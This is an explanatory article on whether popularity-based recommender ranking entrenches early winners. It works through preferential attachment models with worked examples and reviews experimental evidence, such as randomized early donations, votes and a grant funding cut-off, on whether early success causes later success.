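# Cumulative advantage in AI recommendation: whether popularity ranking entrenches early winners, and how to tell

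## The entrenchment argument and its terms

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something now causes faster gains of it later. Researchers have studied it in science, culture and markets. It is relevant to recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, videos, posts or products each platform user sees, because many of them favour items that other people have already chosen. According to the entrenchment argument, this can keep an early leader ahead of items that people would otherwise prefer.

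Suppose two new songs, A and B, come out on the same day and have equal appeal, meaning that listeners would choose each equally often if they saw neither play counts nor a ranking that depends on them. In the first hour, A gets ten plays because a café happens to leave it on repeat, and B gets none. Both songs then enter a feed that lists songs by total plays, the simplest form of popularity ranking. Each day, 20 listeners play the song in the top slot and 10 play the one below it. After ten days A has 210 plays and B has 100, so A's lead has grown from 10 plays to 110 entirely because of the songs' positions in the feed.

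### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton gave cumulative advantage its best-known name in his 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*. Drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he described how eminent scientists get far more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". To find cases where the work was roughly the same but the reputations differed, Merton looked at joint papers and at discoveries that several people made independently. In one anecdote that comes close to an experiment, a committee of the British Association turned down a paper that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton added a pair of back-to-back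 papers by the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby. The paper with the better-known Lewontin as senior author had drawn about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The two papers were not perfectly matched, because one set out a method and the other gave the results of applying it.

Cumulative advantage is the broader idea, and Merton applied it to institutions as well as people. Research centres that have proved themselves get more money, and their prestige then attracts the more promising students. Six American universities produced 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel prizes. Those figures don't show how much of the gap the universities caused and how much came from picking good students. Merton's 1988 paper adds that the gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". *Cumulative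 (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) reserves "cumulative advantage" for what happens within one person's life and "Matthew effect" for what happens between people, but many writers use the two terms for the same process. Formal versions of cumulative advantage are called preferential attachment.

### How a ranked recommender works

Few platforms sort by raw play counts as the imaginary feed does. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, academic papers and leaked documents. Automated filters remove banned material. A quick, rough method then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, down to 500 or so candidates for a particular user. A slower model scores each candidate, and the software sorts them by score. A last step adjusts the order, for instance to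 stop one account from filling the screen, and the user sees the top of the list.

The score is mostly a forecast of what the user will do. In the code that X released in May 2026 for its For You feed, a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting and blocking the author, and the software adds them up with weights:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

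Blocking and reporting carry negative weights. This formula doesn't include a post's popularity, but popularity can still affect the scores through the data. Users respond to what they see, the platform logs their responses, and those logs are used to produce the next round of scores. An engagement-trained recommender is a system that learns from clicks, plays or watch time and is then retrained on users' responses to its recommendations.

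De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that people can only respond to items the platform has shown them, so a missing click in such logs may reflect a lack of exposure (the number of times an item is shown) rather than a lack of interest. They add that ranking magnifies differences. If the model puts the chance of a play at 5.1 percent for item A and 5.0 percent for item B, A is ranked higher, and the gap in attention can be far larger than the gap in score.

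The two songs would face something similar on Spotify. The company's account of its recommendations, updated in March 2026, lists searching, listening, skipping and saving among the actions that shape what a listener gets next. If many users interact with a particular search result, Spotify is also likely to recommend that result to others who search for similar things. Each of A's ten plays therefore gives Spotify evidence about who enjoys A, but it has no such evidence yet for B.

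### Concentration, persistence, path dependence and entrenchment

Discussions of "rich get richer" effects often run together four things that can occur separately.

Concentration is how unequally attention is divided among items at one time, whichever items lead. Two measures of it are common. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every item gets the same amount, towards 1, when one item out of many gets everything. It compares every item with every other. If $n$ items have shares of attention $s_1$ to $s_n$ that add up to 1, the formula is

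$$G = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} |s_i - s_j|$$

For four songs with 10, 10, 10 and 70 percent of plays, $G$ is 0.45. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so the same four songs score 100 + 100 + 100 + 4,900 = 5,200. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600. A monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000.

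The HHI and the Gini coefficient can give very different results when many items are never played. Suppose four songs split all plays equally and another 996 songs get none. The HHI is 2,500 with or without the 996, but including them raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.996. Results can also depend on whether concentration is measured for each person or across the whole population. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) modelled repeated retraining on retail and music-streaming data and found that heavier use of recommendations may make each person's consumption more varied while demand across the population often becomes more concentrated.

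Persistence means that the same items stay in front. Suppose the four songs above take turns, with a different one drawing 70 percent of plays each week. The Gini coefficient is 0.45 every week, but over the four weeks combined each song has 25 percent of plays and the coefficient is 0. If one song led throughout, the coefficient would be 0.45 both in each week and over the four weeks combined.

Path dependence occurs when chance early events lead runs of the same process to different outcomes. Song A finished with 210 plays and song B with 100 because the café picked A. If it had picked B, the same feed would have given B 210 plays and A 100. This luck matters a great deal to the two musicians, but listeners lose little because the songs are equally appealing.

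Entrenchment is a lasting lead of a less appealing item over a more appealing one, held because the leader was ahead early. In the example, suppose instead that B would draw 60 percent of plays in a blind choice and A 40 percent. B then earns 1.5 times as many plays as A would in the same slot, which is 30 a day at the top or 15 below. A still has its ten lucky plays, so it takes the top slot and earns 20 a day against B's 15, and B never catches up. If B's blind share were 75 percent, it would earn 30 a day even from the lower slot and pass A within two days. This is self-correction, the opposite of entrenchment. Which of the two occurs depends on how the top slot's advantage compares with the gap in appeal.

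How long a lead must survive to count as "lasting" is partly a judgement. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) describes an "entrenchment effect" in which search engines put already popular pages first and so shut out good new ones. In its model, a good page does reach the popularity it deserves if it stays online for ever, so the harm is delay. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which popularity-ranked search slowed the discovery of a high-quality page by a factor of more than 60, compared with browsing alone. If a news post matters for only a day, a week's delay is as bad for it as permanent obscurity.

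A market can be highly concentrated without any entrenchment. If four songs have blind shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent and their actual shares are the same, the HHI is 5,200 and one song leads every week, but no song has lost out to a worse one. Entrenchment can also make a market slightly less concentrated. In the entrenched market above, A takes 57 percent of daily plays and B takes 43, for an HHI of about 5,100. If plays had followed appeal, B would have led 60 to 40 and the HHI would have been 5,200.

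*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) gives a more dramatic example of how the terms differ. In its simulation, a thousand software agents spent 60 days on a social network, each picking at random from a feed of ten posts, so no post had more appeal than any other. When the feed put posts with the most reactions first, fewer than 2 percent of posts ever reached anyone, and the Gini coefficient of exposure was 0.99, compared with 0.68 when the newest posts came first. About half of the creators never appeared in a feed. By the time posts were ten hours old, the rank correlation between their reactions so far and their later exposure had reached 0.98. The ranking rule alone produced cumulative advantage and extreme concentration, and luck determined which posts won. But no post could lead for more than 72 hours,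 because posts then left the feed, and entrenchment was impossible because there was no better post to hold back.

### The argument in four premises

The worry has taken several forms. Dunivin and Smaldino (2025), in *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, argue that Google Scholar and similar tools bring up highly cited papers, which then collect more citations and crowd out less mainstream work. They grant that a very unequal distribution may also reflect real differences in quality, and that a common set of references helps scientists coordinate. Part of their complaint is about concentration and sameness, and it would stand even if the most cited papers were the best ones. The claim about entrenchment is narrower, and it needs all of the following:

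1. Early popularity brings more exposure. (Ten lucky plays put A in the top slot.)
2. Exposure brings more choices, whatever the item's appeal. (The top slot doubles the plays of either song.)
3. This feedback is strong enough to keep a less appealing item ahead. (The doubling outweighs B's three-to-two advantage in appeal.)
4. No other source of attention, and no turnover of items, undoes the lead. (Nobody looks for B by name, and A never drops out of the feed.)

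The condition about other attention matters because such attention can undo an early lead. Suppose listeners play the songs another 50 times a day after finding them through search or a friend's link. This is self-directed attention, since users start these visits themselves. If the plays split 60 to 40 in favor of B, the more appealing song, A now gains 40 plays a day in total and B gains 45. B therefore catches up even from the lower slot and then takes the top one, with no change to how the feed works. Turnover could also end A's lead: if the feed removed every song after a week, the lead would end with the week, though the next lucky song could take A's place.

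If all four premises hold, whether creators find an audience depends on timing and luck, and better work cannot make up for a slow start. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how hard it becomes for newcomers to get attention, and how creators drift towards formats already known to draw engagement. They also note that rewarding early engagement encourages faking it with bots or click farms. They list keeping creators from leaving as one long-run benefit of spreading exposure more evenly, which gives platforms their own reason to care.

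Audiences would spend time on things they like less than the available alternatives, mostly without knowing it. Pandey and colleagues measure this loss by the average quality of the pages people view, and they ran an experiment on a website of jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers saw either a strict popularity ranking or the same kind of ranking with new pages inserted just below position 20. The proportion of votes that rated an item funny was about 60 percent higher with the new pages inserted.

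## Preferential attachment models and what they predict for early entrants

In a preferential attachment model, an item is more likely to be chosen the more often it has been chosen before. One can use this rule to calculate how much an early lead is worth and how long it lasts. Both depend heavily on details such as how steeply the probability of being chosen rises with popularity and whether new items keep arriving.

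### The Pólya urn

The simplest version dates from the 1920s and is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. If red balls stand for plays of song A and blue balls for plays of song B, each song's chance of getting the next play is proportional to its plays so far. Each song starts with one play, since a song with none could never get any. The songs are equally appealing and differ only in their play counts.

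The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, and the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blues. One of each also has probability 1/3, because red then blue and blue then red each have probability 1/6. After two draws, A is equally likely to have gained zero, one or two plays.

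The same evenness holds at every later stage. Take any particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds. The denominators run 2, 3, and so on up to $n+1$, whatever the order of the colours. The numerators run from 1 to $k$ for the reds and from 1 to $n-k$ for the blues. The sequence therefore has probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ sequences with $k$ reds, and multiplying this count by the probability of each sequence gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. After 99 draws, A is as likely to have gained 3 plays as 50 or 96. In the long run, A's share of plays is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent.

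Any single run nevertheless settles down, because one more ball hardly changes the mix in an urn that already holds thousands. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, worked out how long the lead can keep changing. By their formula, the two colours tie again at any point after the first 10,000 draws in only about 0.8 percent of runs. The process is path dependent because each run converges on a share that differs from run to run.

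The café's ten plays of song A would turn the urn into one with 11 red balls and 1 blue. The chance that A's final share falls below $x$ is then $x^{11}$, so B ends up ahead with probability $(1/2)^{11}$, or 1 in 2,048. The same ten plays would help A far less if they came when each song already had 100, and B's chance would then be about 24 percent.

Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that an urn starting with one ball of each colour produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process without feedback. In that process, chance fixes A's appeal once, at any value from 0 to 1, and each listener then picks A with that probability regardless of what others did. The record of one run, however long, cannot show which process produced it, which is one reason popularity records alone are weak evidence of feedback.

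### Models in which new items keep arriving

The urn only ever has two colours, whereas new songs, papers and web pages keep appearing. The economist Herbert Simon modelled this kind of growth in 1955 in *On a Class of Skew Distribution Functions*, using the words of a text as his example. With some fixed probability the next word is new. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often that word has already appeared. This produces a power law, in which the number of words used $k$ times falls off as a power of $k$, so a few words appear very often and most only once or twice. If a fraction $r$ of words are repeats, the exponent is $1 + 1/r$.

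Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to citations in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. A new paper has no citations, so if its chance of being cited were strictly proportional to its existing citations, it would never receive one. Price avoided this problem by counting publication as a first citation, which makes a paper's chance of being cited proportional to its citations plus one.

The version that most people now cite came later. In 1999 Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, reported power laws in the links between web pages and in the collaborations of film actors, and proposed a model to explain them. It starts with a handful of items. At every step one new item arrives and makes $m$ links to existing items, choosing item $i$ with probability

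$$\Pi_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links item $i$ has. The count includes the $m$ links that an item makes on arrival, so newcomers start from $m$ and Price's difficulty does not arise. As *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out, the central mechanism was already in the earlier work, but the paper came just as the internet was growing and data on large networks were becoming available. It became a founding text of network science.

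Proportional attachment can arise without anyone looking at a popularity count. Krapivsky and Redner's *Organization of Growing Random Networks* describes an author who picks an earlier paper at random and then, with probability $r$, instead cites the paper it cites. Heavily cited papers gain more because more papers lead to them. When $r$ is one half, this gives the same outcome as proportional attachment with one link per newcomer. Hiding play counts from users would therefore not be enough to remove the feedback if people still found items by following other people's choices.

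### The first-mover calculation

Barabási, Albert and Jeong, in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, derived how fast a given item grows on average. Each step hands out $m$ links, and item $i$ gets each of them with probability $k_i / \sum_j k_j$. Every link adds one to the count at both of its ends, so after $t$ steps the counts add up to about $2mt$. Treating $k_i$ as a smooth quantity gives

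$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = m\,\frac{k_i}{2mt} = \frac{k_i}{2t}$$

Dividing by $k_i$ and integrating from the entry time $t_i$, when the item has $m$ links, gives $\ln(k_i/m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(t/t_i)$, or

$$k_i(t) = m\sqrt{\frac{t}{t_i}}$$

Suppose each newcomer makes five links and a million items have arrived. An item that entered at step 100 has $5 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 500$ links, while one that entered at step 10,000 has $5 \times \sqrt{100} = 50$. The earlier entrant has ten times as many links, although the two items are equally appealing.

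When the later item arrives with 5 links, the older one already has 50, or ten times as many. Both then grow by the same percentage at every step, so the gap widens from 45 links to 450 but the ratio stays at ten.

Some of the advantage comes from age, because an older item has had more time to collect links. Barabási and colleagues also solved a version of the model in which newcomers link to existing items at random, regardless of popularity. In that version, the same two items would have about 51 and 28 links, a ratio of 1.8, so feedback accounts for the rest of the tenfold difference.

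On these averages, popularity depends only on order of arrival. The fraction of items with more than $k$ links is $(m/k)^2$, so 1 percent of items have more than 50, and those are the first 1 percent to arrive. But the formula leaves out luck. Krapivsky and Redner worked out the full distribution of links for items of a given age when each newcomer makes one link, and it is very wide. In that case, the item from step 100 has 100 links on average and the item from step 10,000 has 10, but if we treat their histories as independent, the younger item has more links about 8 percent of the time.

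It is much harder for a latecomer to become the most popular item. In simulations for *Statistics of Lead Changes in Popularity-Driven Systems*, Krapivsky and Redner found that the leader is one of the first ten items with probability of about 0.9 and comes from outside the first thirty with probability below 0.01. The first item, which began with a one-link head start, led throughout in about 28 percent of runs. Early chance events also have large, lasting effects. If the second link goes to the first item, that item's expected count is permanently a third higher. *Existence of a persistent hub in the convex preferential attachment model* (2013) proves that, with probability one, some item eventually takes the lead and never loses it.

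This permanent leader does not dominate, though. The item from step 100 falls from 0.1 percent of all links at step 10,000 to 0.01 percent at step 1,000,000, because so many other items have joined. The Barabási–Albert model thus has persistence and path dependence, but the top item's share shrinks towards zero. The model cannot have entrenchment, because all its items are equally good.

The square root also depends on the exact form of the rule. If each item's attraction is its count plus a constant $w$, as when some newcomers choose without regard to popularity, the power 1/2 becomes $1/(2+w)$ in Krapivsky and Redner's solution with one link per newcomer. For $w = 2$, entering a hundred times earlier is worth a factor of about 3 instead of 10. For $w = -1/2$, which puts new items at a disadvantage, it is worth a factor of about 22.

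### When attraction is not proportional to popularity

All these models assume that attraction rises linearly with popularity, but there is no general reason why it should. Krapivsky and Redner let it rise as $k^\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1$ is the proportional case. Suppose two songs have 60 and 40 percent of plays. Under proportional attachment, the leader has a 60 percent chance of getting the next play, so on average its share stays the same. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the chance is 55 percent, so its share tends to fall towards one half. With $\gamma = 2$, the chance is 69 percent, so its share tends to rise.

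Suppose each newcomer to a growing network links to an existing item with probability proportional to that item's number of links raised to the power $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the most popular item gains links only at a logarithmic pace, and extremely popular items are much rarer than under a power law. When $\gamma$ is above 1, a single item ends up with links from nearly all the others. Krapivsky and Redner compare this to gelation, the point at which a liquid sets. When $\gamma$ exceeds 2, there is some chance that every newcomer forever links to the first item and to nothing else. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023) calls such an item a "bible". For $\gamma = 3$, the chance of this is 27 percent.

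In *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*, Oliveira and Spencer proved the single-winner result by giving each item its own independent clock. When an item has been chosen $k$ times, its wait for the next choice is random, with an average of $1/f(k)$, where $f(k)$ is its attraction. The item whose clock rings first gets the next choice, which reproduces the original model exactly.

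If $f(k) = k^2$, an item's average waits between choices are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These add up to about 1.64, so the item collects infinitely many choices in a finite time. One item does this first, when all the others have only finitely many choices, so after some point it must have received every choice. Under proportional attachment, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so no item collects infinitely many choices in a finite time, and every item keeps gaining choices.

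The clocks also explain when a lead becomes permanent without becoming a monopoly. The variance of each wait is $1/f(k)^2$. If these variances add up to a finite total, the randomness still to come eventually becomes too small to reverse what has already happened, and the lead stops changing hands. If the total is infinite, later luck always outweighs earlier luck in the end. For a fixed set of equally appealing items, *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* sets out the three resulting regimes, and *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends the two conditions to attraction that is itself partly random. With $f(k) = k^\gamma$ they come to this:

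| Exponent | Does one item take every choice from some point on? | Does the lead stop changing hands? |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ up to 1/2 | No | No |
| $\gamma$ above 1/2, up to 1 | No | Yes |
| $\gamma$ above 1 | Yes | Yes |

In *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks*, Banerjee and Bhamidi (2020) found the same dividing line at 1/2 for networks that keep adding items, under some technical conditions.

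In the middle row, with $\gamma = 3/4$ and a fixed set of equally good songs, one song eventually takes a permanent lead, but its percentage lead shrinks towards zero. A chart would show the same song at the top every week even though the plays were almost evenly split. A permanent lead is therefore weak evidence of strong feedback.

Mixing in some random choice can also shrink early leads relative to the totals. Barabási and colleagues examined a variant with a fixed number of items, in which each new link joins an item picked at random to one picked by popularity. In their equations, an early lead grows as the square root of time, while every item's total grows in direct proportion to time. When the totals have grown a hundredfold, the lead has grown only tenfold, so it is a tenth as large relative to the totals as it was.

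### Fitness and the better latecomer

The models so far concern items of equal appeal, which makes them useful for studying luck but leaves out the main question about entrenchment. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, added differences between items because real newcomers, including some web pages and research papers, do quickly overtake older rivals. Each item gets a fixed fitness $\eta$, and its attraction is fitness times popularity:

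$$\Pi_i = \frac{\eta_i k_i}{\sum_j \eta_j k_j}$$

Between two items with equal counts, fitness alone decides the odds, so it plays the part of appeal. The total in the denominator grows in proportion to time, as before, and the same integration gives

$$k_i(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{\eta_i/C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how fitness varies across all items. If every item is equally fit, $C/\eta$ is 2 and the square root returns. Otherwise a fitter item grows with a higher power of time, and a higher power always wins eventually.

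"Eventually" can be a very long time. Take the items from steps 100 and 10,000 again, and let the later one be $r$ times as fit. Setting their two counts equal gives the moment at which it catches up:

$$\log_{10} t = \frac{4r - 2}{r - 1}$$

A latecomer that is twice as fit catches up once a million items have arrived, one that is 1.5 times as fit once a hundred million have, and one that is 10 percent fitter once $10^{24}$ have, which is far more items than any platform will ever hold. The process is self-correcting in theory in all three cases, but a modest quality advantage makes no practical difference to a newcomer that arrives this late.

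A better item can trail for a long time even if it starts at the same time as its rival. Jiang and colleagues studied two items that start together with different fitness, which is equivalent to a Pólya urn biased toward the fitter item. The fitter item always takes a permanent lead eventually. But if its edge is 10 percent and each item starts with a single choice, the weaker item in this model is still ahead in about 30 percent of runs after 10,000 choices, and in more than 20 percent after a million. If people chose independently with the same 10 percent edge, the weaker item's chance of being ahead after 10,000 choices would be about one in a million. Jiang and colleagues call this delay the "struggle of the fittest". They also found that the chance of a very long struggle depends mainly on how many choices the fitter item starts with, and much less on its rival's starting count. In this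 model, a small early boost for the better item therefore does more to prevent long delays than an equal handicap on its rival.

Fitness can also produce a dominant item without any unfairness. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási showed that this depends on how fitness is distributed. In most cases the fittest items gain the most links, but their shares of the total still shrink over time. If items close to the maximum fitness are rare enough, however, the fittest one keeps a fixed fraction of all links however many rivals arrive. The title refers to a gas whose particles collapse into their lowest energy state, a process with the same mathematics. Bianconi and Barabási suggest Microsoft's hold on operating systems as a possible example. A large, stable market share is consistent with this explanation, but an inferior product with a head start could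 also hold one under faster-than-proportional attachment.

### Ageing

In the fitness model an old item never loses its attraction, which is why a slightly better newcomer has to wait so long. Most news posts and songs do fade, and so do most scientific papers. Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási built this into a model of citations in their 2013 paper *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. A paper's attraction is the product of its fitness, its citations so far plus a constant $m$, and an ageing factor that rises soon after publication and then slowly declines. At age $t$ its citations are

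$$c(t) = m\left[e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the paper's fitness, scaled by a constant that is the same for all papers, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe how quickly the paper ages. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 toward 1 as the paper gets older. As $\Phi$ approaches 1, the paper's total citations approach $m(e^\lambda - 1)$, a formula that does not include the publication date.

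With $m = 30$, the value Wang and colleagues used, a paper with $\lambda = 1$ finishes with about 52 citations and a paper with $\lambda = 2$ with about 192, regardless of which was published first. Suppose the older paper has $\lambda = 1$ and has already reached its 52 citations, and that papers go through half of their ageing curve in five years (with $\sigma = 1$). A new paper that is twice as fit passes the older paper's total after five years, and one that is only 10 percent fitter passes it after about nineteen years. That is slow, but without ageing the same 10 percent edge required $10^{24}$ arrivals.

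Ageing protects newcomers from old leaders but does little for an item that was unlucky at launch. Early citations still attract more citations in this model, and a good paper that few people noticed in its first years has less and less time to recover. A ranking can imitate ageing by comparing each item only with others of about the same age. Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018) found in simulations that this brought popularity closer to quality than ranking by raw counts did (*The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*).

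### The same two songs under three rules

These models are easiest to compare from the same starting position. Songs A and B each begin with one play, and the café's ten plays bring A to 11. B is the better song, and listeners choosing blind between the two pick it 60 percent of the time, so its fitness is 1.5 times A's. Neither song ages, and no other songs arrive.

| Attraction rises with | Chance that B gets the next play | What happens to B |
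|---|---|---|
| the square root of plays | 31% | Typically overtakes after a little over 100 plays and settles at 69% of the total |
| plays | 12% | Always overtakes, typically after about 5,000 plays, and ends with nearly all of them |
| the square of plays | 1.2% | Has an 87% chance of never being played again |

The bottom row is entrenchment, which time does not undo. Oliveira showed in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that when attraction rises faster than popularity, an item that holds more than half of an already large total will almost certainly keep its lead, even against an equally good rival.

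In the other two rows, feedback works against B, the better song, at first, but B recovers and finishes with more than the 60 percent it would have had if nobody's choice had influenced anyone else's. After 1,000 plays, A would probably be ahead under the proportional rule and B under the square-root rule, even though B eventually wins under both.

"Rich get richer" describes all three rows, since the song with more plays starts out more likely to get the next one. The phrase therefore covers a family of models, only some of which entrench early leaders. The outcome depends on how steeply attraction rises with popularity, how much better the trailing item is, and how long each item keeps attracting people. Ranked lists add a complication, because an item's advantage there comes from its position and not directly from its count.

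## Evidence that early success causes later success

When a song with many plays gets many more, the earlier plays may have drawn listeners in, or the song may just be good. Preferential attachment models assume the first explanation. To separate the two, researchers need cases in which early success had little or nothing to do with merit. Some have created such cases by assigning early success at random. Others have looked for near ties, where one person won and an almost equal rival did not.

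### Success handed out at random

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published experiments on four live websites. On each site they gave an early success to some users or projects, chosen at random, and recorded how other people then responded. Since only chance decided who got the gift, the two groups should have been about equally good to begin with. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes the paper at length, and University College London's announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), gives the main result for each site:

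| Site | Sample | Gift | Later success | Without gift | With gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new, unfunded projects | A donation | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new, unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | A "very helpful" rating from others within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1 percent of editors | An award | At least one more award within five months | 31% | 40% |
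| Change.org (petitions) | 200 early-stage petitions | 12 signatures | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

The gaps lasted throughout the observation period. Kickstarter projects that received the gift got 2.49 further donations on average, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

These successes are modest, though. Three of the four measures record only whether someone got at least one more donation, award or signature, which is far short of a hit. The Epinions test used only reviews that the researchers considered very helpful, so it can't show whether a boost would have helped a bad one. On Kickstarter, a donation also brings a project closer to its funding goal, which may have mattered more to later donors than its popularity.

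Part of the effect in the Wikipedia result could come from winners' extra effort rather than from the way others treat a prize winner. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, had already found that an award made top editors 60 percent more productive, and an editor who does more work may well deserve the next award.

### Larger gifts

Under proportional attachment, a bigger gift should bring a much bigger response. Van de Rijt's group tested this in a second Kickstarter experiment, in which each project received nothing, 1 percent of its goal from one donor, or 4 percent from four donors. Further donors then gave to 32 percent of the projects with no gift, 74 percent of those with one initial donor, and 87 percent of those with four. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

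Some of this flattening occurs because the measure can't go above 100 percent. But the returns also shrink if one counts failures instead. The first donor cut the share of projects that attracted nobody from 68 percent to 26 percent, a fall of more than three-fifths. The next three donors together only halved it, to 13 percent.

The petition result was the weakest of the four. Petitions that received the gift drew an average of 2.32 further signatures, compared with 1.74 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore repeated the experiment with 400 petitions of their own. All asked US state governments to tax the rich more, differing only in the state, the tax and the wording. Each petition began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers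 who supported all 400.

Petitions that began with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 new ones, while those that began with 59 gained 0.81. This time the effect was statistically significant but tiny, since it took about 150 starting signatures to bring in one more. These figures leave out people who signed several of the petitions, one of whom signed 321. With repeat signers included, the trend was not significant.

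The petitions that started with the most signatures had about twelve times as many as those that started with the fewest, and they drew 1.7 times as many new ones. Under proportional attachment, they would have drawn about twelve times as many. An attraction exponent of about 0.2 would produce the observed ratio, and if items are equally appealing, an exponent that low is too weak to make any lead permanent. The estimate is crude because it rests on less than one new signature per petition. New signatures also rose fastest at the top of the range of starting counts, so the petitions are evidence of weak feedback but not of diminishing returns.

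None of these petitions had enough signatures to reach Change.org's homepage or its list of popular petitions. Visitors to some petitions saw a higher signature count, but the higher count didn't bring more visitors. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues warn that the combined feedback could be much stronger where popularity also brings exposure.

### First votes on comments

A single early up-vote can raise a comment's later ratings. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news-discussion site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote over five months. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment was 32 percent more likely to rate it favourably if it had been given an up-vote than if it had been left alone. Up-voted comments finished with average ratings 25 percent higher and were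 30 percent more likely to end up with a very high rating.

Unlike the undeserved up-votes, the undeserved down-votes had no lasting effect on this site. They attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant.

An early vote might affect later votes by attracting a different kind of voter or by changing what people think of the comment. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the team could test this because it observed the same users repeatedly and knew when they chose not to vote. The fake votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little sign that those votes attracted unusually positive people. The proportion of up-votes also rose within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was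 a change of opinion.

Up-votes snowballed for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons. Duncan Watts, who worked on the Music Lab experiments on song downloads, asked whether its users were unusually positive. *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the site did not sort comments by popularity, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page.

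In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) experimented with votes on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later. One up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average and its chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by about 25 percent. Up-voted comments showed no clear gain in their average score. The averages are uncertain because a few posts collect most of the votes, but an up-vote also helped posts in tests based on rank order.

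In an experiment on Reddit, down-votes lowered final scores by 5 percent for posts and 37 percent for comments. This may be because a down-voted comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the score. However, the experiment did not separate the influence of the vote from the effect of position, and Reddit's users may simply behave differently from users of other sites.

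### Applicants on either side of a funding line

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the Dutch Veni grant, which gives €250,000 to recent PhDs. Committees score the proposals and fund everyone above a fixed cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same score, and a slightly different committee might have swapped them, so which of them gets the grant is close to random. If later success rises smoothly with rank but jumps at the cut-off, the grant itself is the likely cause of the jump. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

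Bol and colleagues found that 26 percent of applicants just above the funding line later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those just below. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, over twice as much, not counting the Veni grant itself. Of the narrow winners, 28 percent had become full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

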